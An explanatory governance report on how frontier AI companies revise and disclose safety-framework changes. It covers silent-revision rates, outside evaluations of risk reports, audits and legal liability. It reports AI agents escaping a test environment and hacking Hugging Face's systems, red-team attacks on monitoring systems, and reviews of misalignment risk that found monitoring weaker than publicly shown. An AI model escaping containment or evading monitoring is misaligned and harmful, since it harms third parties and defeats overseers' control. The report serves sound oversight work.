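Anthropic made 86 material changes to its policy between versions 2.2 and 3.0. Zhu classed 28 as announced, 31 as partially announced and 27 as silent. The strict rate, which counts both silent and partially announced changes, is 67%. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 31%.

One of the 27 silent changes removed a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards than the baseline. Another moved commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document, but Anthropic did not connect that document with the commitments in its account of the revision.

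Changes that are only partly announced are easier to overlook. Version 2.2 required a comprehensive assessment after at least a fourfold increase in a model's effective compute (a measure of training resources that also reflects better methods), or after six months of accumulated improvements. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it gave the new schedule, a risk report every three to six months, but did not mention that it had removed the fourfold trigger.

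Even the strict rate can count a change as announced when the company described it only in general terms. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to delete model weights in certain security situations, and version 3.0 omits that promise. Zhu counted the removal as announced because Anthropic had written that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". That phrase suggests the direction of the change, but few readers would infer from it that Anthropic had removed this particular promise.

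Anthropic's account of the revision ran to more than 14,000 words, by Zhu's count, but contained only three discrete items.

### Results across the companies

Eight of the twelve traced revisions came with an account of the changes. The other four, all xAI's, did not, so they have no silent revision rate. The eight revisions contain 392 material changes, of which 252 are silent on the strict reading (64%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 69%) and 118 on the lenient reading (30%). The other 134 changes (34%) are silent only on the strict reading, because the company mentioned the subject but left readers to find the change. The strict rate ranges from 48% for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86% for Microsoft's.

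These rates depend on how finely a researcher divides a policy into commitments. If a company rewrites a section and mentions only the section as a whole in its changelog, splitting that section into more commitments raises the rate. Zhu therefore repeated the calculation by section, counting a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

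Across all twelve revisions, companies made 306 changes to existing commitments, of which 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Companies also added 173 new commitments. With those included, the 230 make up just under half of all material changes. The 75% figure therefore doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall, and counting changes can't show whether a new reporting duty makes up for a lost limit on deployment.

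Companies were also less clear about loosening a commitment than about tightening one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. So companies mentioned the subject of both kinds of change about equally often, but were less likely to make clear what had changed when they weakened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for example, announced in 2025 that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability levels. In one definition, it had changed the benchmark from the rate of AI progress in 2020–2024 to the vaguer "historical rates". It had also replaced "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development with "has been used", so the ability alone no longer met the definition.

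Zhu does not conclude that anyone meant to hide the weakenings, since the people who write changelogs may be more enthusiastic about new measures. The gap has the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, but several contain only two or four strengthenings. The statistical test of the gap (p = 0.022) also treats every change as independent, although changes in one revision share the same account and often the same drafters.

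There is only weak evidence that the form of the account matters. Revisions with an itemised changelog had a strict rate of 61%, against 70% for those with only a narrative explanation, but with eight revisions that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Zhu puts more weight on the number of items a company published, which has a rank correlation of −0.58 with the strict rate, and contrasts Microsoft (six items for 21 changes, with a rate of 86%) with OpenAI (twelve items for 42 changes, with a rate of 57%). But both companies published one item for every 3.5 changes, so the number of items per change can't explain the difference between them. Across all eight revisions, that ratio has almost no correlation with the strict rate (−0.13). The content of the items probably matters more than their number.

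The coding is also open to doubt. A Claude model helped with the first pass, Zhu reviewed many of its decisions, and further runs of Claude models checked the results. Zhu was the only human coder. The models agreed closely on which changes were material, but much less on which ones the companies had announced. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty, and their agreement with Zhu's codes was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

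The strict rate is more dependable than the lenient rate. When Zhu re-examined 249 disputed decisions, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. It would still help if people, or models from another company, repeated the coding, especially because Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu has released the coding sheet and the documents, so others can do this. Judging whether 64% is high would also require studying another industry, because no comparable figure exists for other kinds of safety standard.

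### What redlines and archives add

A redline marks every textual change, so Zhu defines the rate of silent changes in redlined revisions as zero. To test that assumption, Zhu traced all of a small redlined revision, Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026. Anthropic described the changes as mostly clarificatory. Among 61 commitments, Zhu found four material weakenings and one material addition, all marked in the redline. A reader with only Anthropic's changelog and version history would have missed two of the five changes on the strict reading and one on the lenient reading.

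The redline showed that words had changed but not whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker, and Anthropic did not state the direction of two of the five changes anywhere. Readers also had to separate the material edits from new dates and small corrections. That is manageable with fifteen marked passages, but a redline of a complete rewrite would be mostly crossed-out text. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for the rewrite that became version 3.0.

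Readers can check a changelog only if the earlier texts are still available. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document on its legal duties, has an itemised changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. When Zhu collected the documents, the portal that hosts the framework no longer had the first three versions. According to the changelog, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories of systemic risk in March 2026, but readers can't check whether it made them stricter or looser.

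A company can also replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most made only trivial corrections, but one in March 2025 made two material changes to Meta's framework. For one of these changes, Meta deleted the words "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covers, so that it covered only models that exceed existing frontier capabilities.

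### A procedure for recording changes

The company can avoid most of these problems if it records changes as it makes them:

1. Give every commitment a permanent identifier, as for safety controls.
2. Keep every version online at a permanent address. Even a corrected typo gets a new version number.
3. Publish a redline on the same day as the new text.
4. Compare the two versions commitment by commitment, using the six tests of materiality. Someone who did not draft the revision should do this.
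5. List each material change, with the old rule, the new rule, its direction and the reason.
6. Once a year, combine these lists in the governance report and compare the policy at the start of the period with the policy at the end.

The fourth step is meant to catch changes that the changelog missed. Zhu suggests that the people who planned a revision describe it by the themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments that changed under each theme. A colleague who starts from the redline is more likely to find those commitments.

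The yearly comparison matters because small changes to a threshold could add up to a large one over several revisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, offers a useful precedent. A section near the start lists changes to the policy since the previous risk report, including both revised thresholds.

The resulting list might look like this, with invented entries. SC-014 is the biological-weapons filter from the earlier example.

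| Identifier | Old rule | New rule | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC-014 | The filter covers all models | The filter covers all models except the internal coding assistant | Weaker: scope | It blocked routine work on research software |
| SC-022 | Staff test the monitoring system once a year | An outside team tests it every six months | Stronger: who acts, and how often | Staff tests missed two faults in 2025 |
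| SC-031 | Safety framework: outside auditors review security every year | Security policy: outside auditors review security "regularly" | Moved, and weaker: trigger | The company merged its security documents |

The third entry shows why a company should compare the old and new wording when it moves a commitment to another document. "Moved to the security policy" would be true, but it would not show that the yearly deadline was lost. If a change strengthens a commitment in some ways and weakens it in others, the company should report both, although Zhu's coding allowed only one.

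Anthropic has written entries like these. Its changelog entry for version 3.4 lists five changes and gives the earlier rule for some of them. For instance, the policy used to require the company to share fully unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance, and now requires it to share them with at least 200 employees. Anthropic said it made this change because some of the information is sensitive and the company has grown. The same changelog covers the much larger revision to version 3.0 in two sentences and a link.

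Listing every material change is also practical when a company rewrites its policy. At 40 words each, entries for all 86 material changes in version 3.0 would take about 3,400 words, roughly a quarter of the length of Anthropic's narrative account. The company could put the changes that weaken safety controls first for readers who don't want to read the whole list.

Redlines also cover only the text of a policy, and a company can switch off a filter without editing the policy. It therefore needs a second log, compiled from the approvals that staff must get before they change a control. Anthropic's archive of safety goals comes close to this. *Previous goals* (2026) lists each former goal with its dated versions, its status and an explanation of what happened to it. One goal included a process for checking a sample of Claude's training data against its constitution, the document that sets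 out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it no longer ran this check routinely, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Readers can therefore see the change and the reason for it, even if they disagree with the decision.

The archive also lets readers check whether Anthropic is keeping a promise about its goals. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promises to try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't carry it out. In May 2026 it moved the deadline for the first phase of a project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September, and explained that it had shifted the resources to another security goal. Readers who had only the current page would have seen the September date and assumed the project was on time.

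A list of weakenings could discourage a company from correcting a rule that doesn't work. In discussing version 3.0, GovAI argued that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, and some of the weakenings in Zhu's study may well have been improvements. Printing the reason beside each change lets the company explain why the change was justified. The harder problem is that managers may make vaguer commitments from the start so that they never have to report a change. The inventory of specific controls is the best protection against that.

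### Why a duty to justify changes is not enough

The state laws' 30-day rule requires a justification, and the EU Code requires a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, but neither requires a list of the individual changes. A company that made ten changes to its framework, nine of which loosened a commitment, could publish the new text with the explanation that it had "updated our safeguards to reflect advances in evaluation science". That is a justification, possibly a good one, but readers would not learn what any of the ten changes was. The EU Code requires more, but a company could probably satisfy it with a line such as "we made our testing requirements more flexible". Many of the partial announcements in Zhu's study look much like that.

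There is no sign yet that the duty to justify revisions has made them clearer. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five completed after. Eight revisions are far too few to show that the law made things worse.

Zhu proposes that regulators require companies to list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline would satisfy this requirement. That seems too lenient, because Zhu's own test found that a redline can leave out the direction. A better rule would require both the list and the redline, since readers can use the redline to check that the list is complete, and the list explains the changes the redline shows. It should also require companies to keep earlier versions online.

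Companies would still decide which changes were material, and a regulator would have to check some of those decisions. The EU's AI Office could start checking now, without a new law, because companies that signed the Code already send it the full text of every update along with the changelog.

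## Checking whether the report is true and complete

A regulator can compare two versions of a policy to see what a company promised, but this does not show whether the company's filters were running. Anyone who wants to rely on a safety control needs to know whether the company has disclosed it, whether the disclosure is true, and whether the control is adequate for the danger it addresses.

Anthropic's filters against biological weapons show that a company can truthfully disclose a control without disclosing its gaps. The company first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but according to The Next Web, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. During those eleven months, Anthropic had disclosed the control, and someone who tested the public chatbot would probably have found it working. But the disclosure was incomplete, and 133 million conversations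 had no such protection. Anthropic deserves credit for revealing the gap itself in its August 2026 risk report, though being candid about a control doesn't mean the control is good.

No single kind of check covers disclosure, truth and adequacy equally well.

| Check | What the checker examines | Disclosed? | True? | Adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public scorecard | Published documents, sometimes a survey | Yes | Rarely | Only as the graders' opinion |
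| Review of an internal report | The company's private account of its risks | Yes | In part, by testing whether the evidence supports the conclusion | In part |
| Embedded evaluation | Systems, data and staff | Yes | Yes, within the agreed scope | Yes, within the agreed scope |
| Compliance audit | Records, set against the company's own rules | Yes | Yes | Only if the rules set a high enough standard |

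### Scores from public documents

Outsiders can score a company without its permission, so scorecards cover companies that would never give an evaluator internal access. But the scores depend on what each company chooses to publish.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used 30 yes-or-no indicators to score 16 companies on the eight promises they had made to the American government. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13%.

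The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence, so the average measures disclosure and doesn't show how easily someone could steal a model. A company may have good reasons not to describe how it detects insider threats, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some of the companies also do little model development, so a promise to guard model weights barely applies to them.

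Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making commitments, companies publish what they have done about each one. A governance report could easily include this. They particularly want companies to say whether they changed anything because of the promise. A company that was already testing its models in 2022 could truthfully claim to have kept a 2023 promise to test them, even if the promise changed nothing.

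The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and use after release. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from changes to the index, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, which makes the two averages hard to compare.

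IBM scored 95 in the 2025 edition, far above the average. But Wang and colleagues, using evidence from a year earlier, had found too little to give IBM and 10 other companies any points for protecting model weights. The two results are compatible, because a company can disclose a lot about its training data and nothing about its security.

Stelling and colleagues assessed a narrower subject, the safety frameworks of twelve companies, against a much stricter standard. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

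Governance had the widest gap between ordinary and best practice. The median score was 20%, but a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 75%. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. These findings are useful to anyone who wants to know who can overrule whom, and companies could act on them at little expense.

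Stelling and colleagues warn that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that a company's practice may differ from its documents. They calculate that a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Since the score depends on the framework's text, a company could reach that score by rewriting the document without changing its safeguards.

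The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to judging adequacy. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts graded each company in six areas covering 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

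Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, which covers its strategy, internal monitoring and research for preventing a catastrophe caused by very advanced AI. That D+ was still the joint highest grade in the area. Readers who saw only the overall C+ would miss the difference between Anthropic's grades for information sharing and existential safety.

Even the information-sharing grade mixes ten indicators, including whether a company answered the institute's own survey, signed the EU Code or endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company can improve on some of these just by signing something. The experts also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between an A and an F.

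| Scoring effort | Evidence | Result | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Documents published by 16 companies up to the end of 2024 | Average 53% | The company published evidence of keeping its White House promises |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Company disclosures about their models | Average 40 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 | The company is open about how it builds and distributes models |
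| Stelling and colleagues | Twelve safety frameworks | Median 18%, highest 34% | The framework contains commitments common in other dangerous industries |
| Future of Life Institute | Public material and a survey, up to June 2026 | Best grade C+ | Seven experts think well of the company's practices, as far as they can see them |

A company can do well on disclosure and badly on safety because an indicator such as "reports safety evaluations" earns the same point whatever the evaluations found. A company that reported that its filter stopped 40% of attacks would score as well as one that reported 97%, and better than one whose filter stopped 99% but didn't report it. This is a sensible way to score transparency, since companies would otherwise have a reason to hide bad results. It is a problem only when readers treat the total score as a safety rating.

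Expert graders can penalise a bad result only after they learn of it. The Future of Life Institute's summary mentioned Anthropic's classifiers as a constructive attempt at safety, although the experts judged the industry's efforts in that area inadequate. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its biological-weapons filters ten weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

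To find such a gap sooner, someone outside the company has to see what it hasn't published. METR, the nonprofit evaluator whose employee attacked Anthropic's monitoring system, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to unpublished material. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see exactly what the public version left out.

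In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic's summary of the results wrongly counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

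METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model couldn't do the work in question. So the conclusion was probably right, but one supporting figure was wrong and the argument was too weak to establish the conclusion. A single verdict of "accurate" or "inaccurate" would have left out two of these findings.

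METR published its original review together with an updated one, which covered the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Other reviewers should also publish both versions. If a company corrects its report before anyone sees the criticism, readers get a better report but never learn how reliable the first version was.

In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It supported the new estimate with eight main claims, arguing among other things that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. This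 may catch mistakes, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so not an independent reviewer, especially on whether Anthropic's models can be trusted.

METR's independent check, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came on 20 October. The three reviewers called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not inspect the monitoring system for this review. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions.

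Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reasons for judging a risk to be low matter as much as the judgment itself. The risk may stay low when a stronger model arrives if the safeguards work, but the conclusion will stop holding as models improve if it depends on their not yet being capable enough to do great harm. A governance report that quoted only METR's agreement that the risk was low would therefore be accurate but quite misleading.

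The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company can have good security reasons to withhold such examples, but the omission made the public report more reassuring than the internal one, and readers of the public version could not have known that.

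Readers of this review still don't know what the withheld examples were, but they know whether those examples make the company's claim look stronger or weaker. They could not have learned that from the company's report or from any scorecard. Every reviewer of a redacted report could be asked to say in one sentence whether the withheld material makes the company's claim look stronger, weaker or about the same.

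METR had far more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR drew on the private report and extensive internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

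The data came from a larger investigation of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. METR's reviewers had internal benchmark scores, computing figures, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, according to a METR description that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They sent Anthropic a report of roughly 100 pages, and the company redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the redactions limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates, and that METR's staff disagreed on some points.

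So METR knew much more in November than in October, but readers could verify less of its reasoning. This trade-off is hard to avoid. The more an opinion depends on confidential data, the more readers have to trust the people who give it, and the more they need to know about the terms those people work under.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

Those terms changed quickly in late 2026. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets evaluators see the information and share reasoned conclusions. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

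Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can object to publicly without revealing the withheld information.

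These rights belong to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. That chapter contains the disclosure about contractors' conversations, so the company can block publication of a review of one of its most serious known failures. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

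OpenAI began with a short pilot. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators were not allowed to say whether it had.

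In November OpenAI announced agreements on more open terms with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Anthropic could veto it | Any part; Anthropic removed nothing |
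| METR's November review of Anthropic | The private report, internal data and staff interviews | Public, after redaction | Any non-public information; METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them |
| Anthropic's lowest tier | Material for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | Part of the approval |
| Anthropic's highest tier | Nearly what an employee sees, with three exclusions | No veto | Narrowly defined; evaluators can object publicly |
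| OpenAI's summer pilot | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Broad summary only | Evaluators could not disclose redactions |
| OpenAI's November agreements | Material within each agreed scope | Independent, with possible delays | Confidential information |

Evaluators' right to disclose redactions is probably the most valuable item in the table for an ordinary reader. A company may have a veto and never use it, as was the case with Anthropic in October. But if evaluators can't say that something is missing, readers can't tell an unedited review from a heavily edited one. A governance report that cites an outside review should therefore reproduce the review's terms, including any veto the company chose not to use.

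Evaluators with generous access may still not be independent. By Anthropic's criteria, they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News, but AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, which it also needs for other research. Experts cited by CNA are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

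METR's record suggests that it will criticise a company that gives it access. The greater danger may be that a company could replace a critical evaluator with a gentler one, perhaps without anyone outside knowing. An annual report could guard against this by listing every evaluator the company engaged during the year and every one whose work ended, with an explanation of why it ended.

The list should also state whether anyone rechecked the repairs. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified this. A second visit to test the patches would take much less time than the original review and would let reviewers check the company's claim.

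### How the Illinois audit differs

Either company could end these arrangements, which are all voluntary. From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly audit with a published summary, so a company can't respond to a critical audit by skipping the next one.

The auditor will also ask a different question from METR, which asked whether the risk from Anthropic's models was low. The state laws set no minimum strength for a safeguard, so an auditor in Illinois has to measure a developer mainly against the developer's own framework. If the developer promises in its framework that an outside team will test a filter every six months, the auditor can ask for the year's two test reports, check their dates and confirm that the testers came from outside. If the developer promises only "appropriate testing", almost any record of testing would meet that standard.

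Many frameworks tend towards vague commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that this vagueness often made it difficult to determine whether a company had kept its commitments, and an auditor would have to determine the same thing. When a commitment is too vague to audit, the auditor should say so in the report. That finding would be more useful than a pass because it would give the company a reason to write something more specific.

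The audit checks whether a company follows its own rules, so a company could pass with inadequate safeguards or fail over a missed deadline despite excellent ones. The auditor may also never look at a filter against fraud or harassment, because the framework doesn't have to cover it. An embedded evaluation complements the audit because it can show whether the rules are good enough.

Independence may be harder to secure than in METR's case. If developers pay their auditors, as companies do for financial audits, each auditor will have an interest in keeping the client. Published fees, fixed terms and a public explanation whenever a company changes auditors would help. Few firms have both the technical knowledge to examine a frontier model and no other business with its developer, so the choice of auditors may be limited in the first years.

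### Levels of assurance

A company would have to commission assurance on its governance report for readers to know whether the whole report is accurate, because neither METR's reviews nor the Illinois audit will establish that. The company would also need to choose how strong an opinion it wanted.

Auditors usually offer two levels of assurance, both set out in ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state that a claim is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, they do less work and state only that they found nothing to suggest that the claim is wrong, which can be true because they checked very little.

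A company can buy different levels of assurance for different parts of the report. Reasonable assurance is practical for the number of contract exceptions or the date of a test, because records exist and the answer is either right or wrong. Limited assurance might be enough for a description of how staff raise concerns. For a claim such as "our safeguards are adequate", an auditor's signature would add little without an expert evaluation of the safeguards, which the report should cite. The company should print the level of assurance beside each section, or readers will assume that a logo on the cover applies to every page.

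To check whether a report is true, an auditor looks for the evidence behind each claim. The auditor could confirm every claim this way and still miss what was left out, so checking whether the report is complete means starting with the company's records and checking whether each item appears in the report.

Suppose a company logs 1,000 changes to its filters in a year. The auditor picks 60 at random and finds all 60 in the report. The auditor can then be about 95% confident that the company left out fewer than 50 of the 1,000. That is decent evidence against widespread omissions, but a sample of 60 has only a 6% chance of including a single omitted change, such as switching off a filter for an important customer. The auditor should therefore check every change that switched off or weakened a control and sample the rest.

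Even this might not have caught the gap at Anthropic. If the filters had never been on for contractors, there would have been no change to log. The auditor would need to start with a list of every way people reach the company's models and check whether the filter was running on each one. This is tedious and requires technical access that a firm used to checking documents may not have asked for.

### Testing a single claim

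Most readers will never see the private version of a governance report, but they can still check the public version reasonably well by choosing one claim that matters to them. They can look for the evidence behind the claim, the date it applies to, who outside the company checked it, and what the company withheld. It is also useful to know which of these the report leaves out.

Here is the test applied to two claims from 2026.

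| | Anthropic: the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | OpenAI: it has patched the vulnerabilities in its production safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | An argument with eight main claims in the August risk report | The company's statement to the evaluators |
| Date | Models as of 15 July; report published on 14 August | Monitoring system as of 21 July; evaluators' summary published on 22 October |
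| Who checked | METR, using the internal report alone | Nobody outside the company, as of the evaluators' summary |
| What the company withheld | Examples that lowered METR's opinion of the monitoring | Most of the 61-page report, and whether OpenAI redacted the summary |

Readers can place some trust in Anthropic's claim for the models it had in July, but stronger models would need a new review. OpenAI's claim may well be true, but until someone tests the patches, customers who depend on them have only the company's statement as evidence.

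## Legal consequences of false or abandoned statements

Under American law, a company is most likely to face legal consequences if it made a false statement about a safeguard. Consequences are less likely if it broke a policy still in force, and very unlikely if it changed the policy before removing the safeguard.

Suppose Hollin, the fictional developer from the section on transparency laws, has a framework that requires a biological-weapons filter on every model, including its internal coding assistant. Hollin switches off the assistant's filter on 2 June 2027.

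| | False statement | Breach of a policy in force | Policy changed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Hollin does | Tells customers in July that the filter covers every model | Switches the filter off while the framework still requires it | Drops the requirement on 1 June and publishes the new text, with a reason, by 1 July |
| California's SB 53 | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | Same | No penalty |
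| New York's RAISE Act | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Same | No penalty |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Same, but only from 2028, when the framework duty begins | No penalty |
| Consumer-protection law | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and, in some states, consumers | Only if the breach makes a public claim misleading or is itself unfair | Usually nothing |
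| Securities law | Securities and Exchange Commission and investors | Only if it makes a statement to investors misleading | Usually nothing |

### Penalties under the state AI laws

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) exempts a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. If Hollin's staff had checked the logs and the logs wrongly showed the filter running, the exemption would probably apply. If an executive sincerely believed the filter was on but nobody had checked, Hollin might have acted in good faith but not reasonably.

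California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the penalty according to the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. For a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The total could be larger because the section doesn't specify how to count violations, so a filter that is off for 30 days might count as one violation or 30.

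The penalty clause also applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no penalty under the clause.

Customers and other members of the public can't sue under any of the three laws, according to Mondaq. Employees have more rights if a company retaliates against them for raising concerns. In California, staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can ask a court for an injunction, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). California's legislature removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, but Illinois protects them.

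No lawsuit seeking SB 53's own penalties was publicly known by early December 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. In at least one public accusation, the Midas Project alleged in February that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required. Fortune reported that OpenAI denied this and considered the relevant wording ambiguous. Ambiguous wording can thus help a company defend itself against a claim that it broke its framework.

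### Why changing the policy usually escapes

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must comply with its framework, but it also writes the framework and can change it. The justification it publishes for a change doesn't have to be a good one. Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024 suggest an example. If a framework set a three-month deadline for evaluations, a company that finished three days late would violate it. But a week before the deadline, the company could extend it to six months without violating anything, although the public would then wait longer for the evaluations.

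Even when a revision is justified, a company faces legal risk for missing a commitment but mostly reputational risk for deleting it.

A company can still face legal trouble over how it drops a commitment. If Hollin published a false reason for removing the filter, that reason could be a misleading statement. If its sales staff kept describing the old rule as current, they would be making new false claims. Switching the filter off on 2 June, before changing the framework on 10 June, would also put the company in breach for eight days, so a governance report should give both dates.

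Consumer-protection law occasionally covers promises that a company later abandons. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Gateway Learning, an educational company, for applying a loosened privacy policy to data it had collected under the old one. A business that bought a long subscription because of a safety promise might make a similar argument if the seller later dropped it, but someone who only benefits from a weapons filter on other people's accounts probably couldn't.

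### Consumer-protection law and California's case against OpenAI

Federal and state bans on deceptive business practices apply to every industry. They have no computing threshold and aren't limited to catastrophic risk, so they can cover false claims that SB 53 would not, such as one about a harassment filter. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can impose an order and seek penalties if the company violates it.

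Complaints about AI companies under these laws predate SB 53. In October 2024, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI for unfair and deceptive practices in its complaint *In re OpenAI* (2024). Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, accusing them of hiding ChatGPT's risks and seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The FTC has since opened an industry-wide investigation that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

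The case closest to governance reports is California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and spent about two and a half days breaking into Hugging Face's systems. It was the first state lawsuit over such attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

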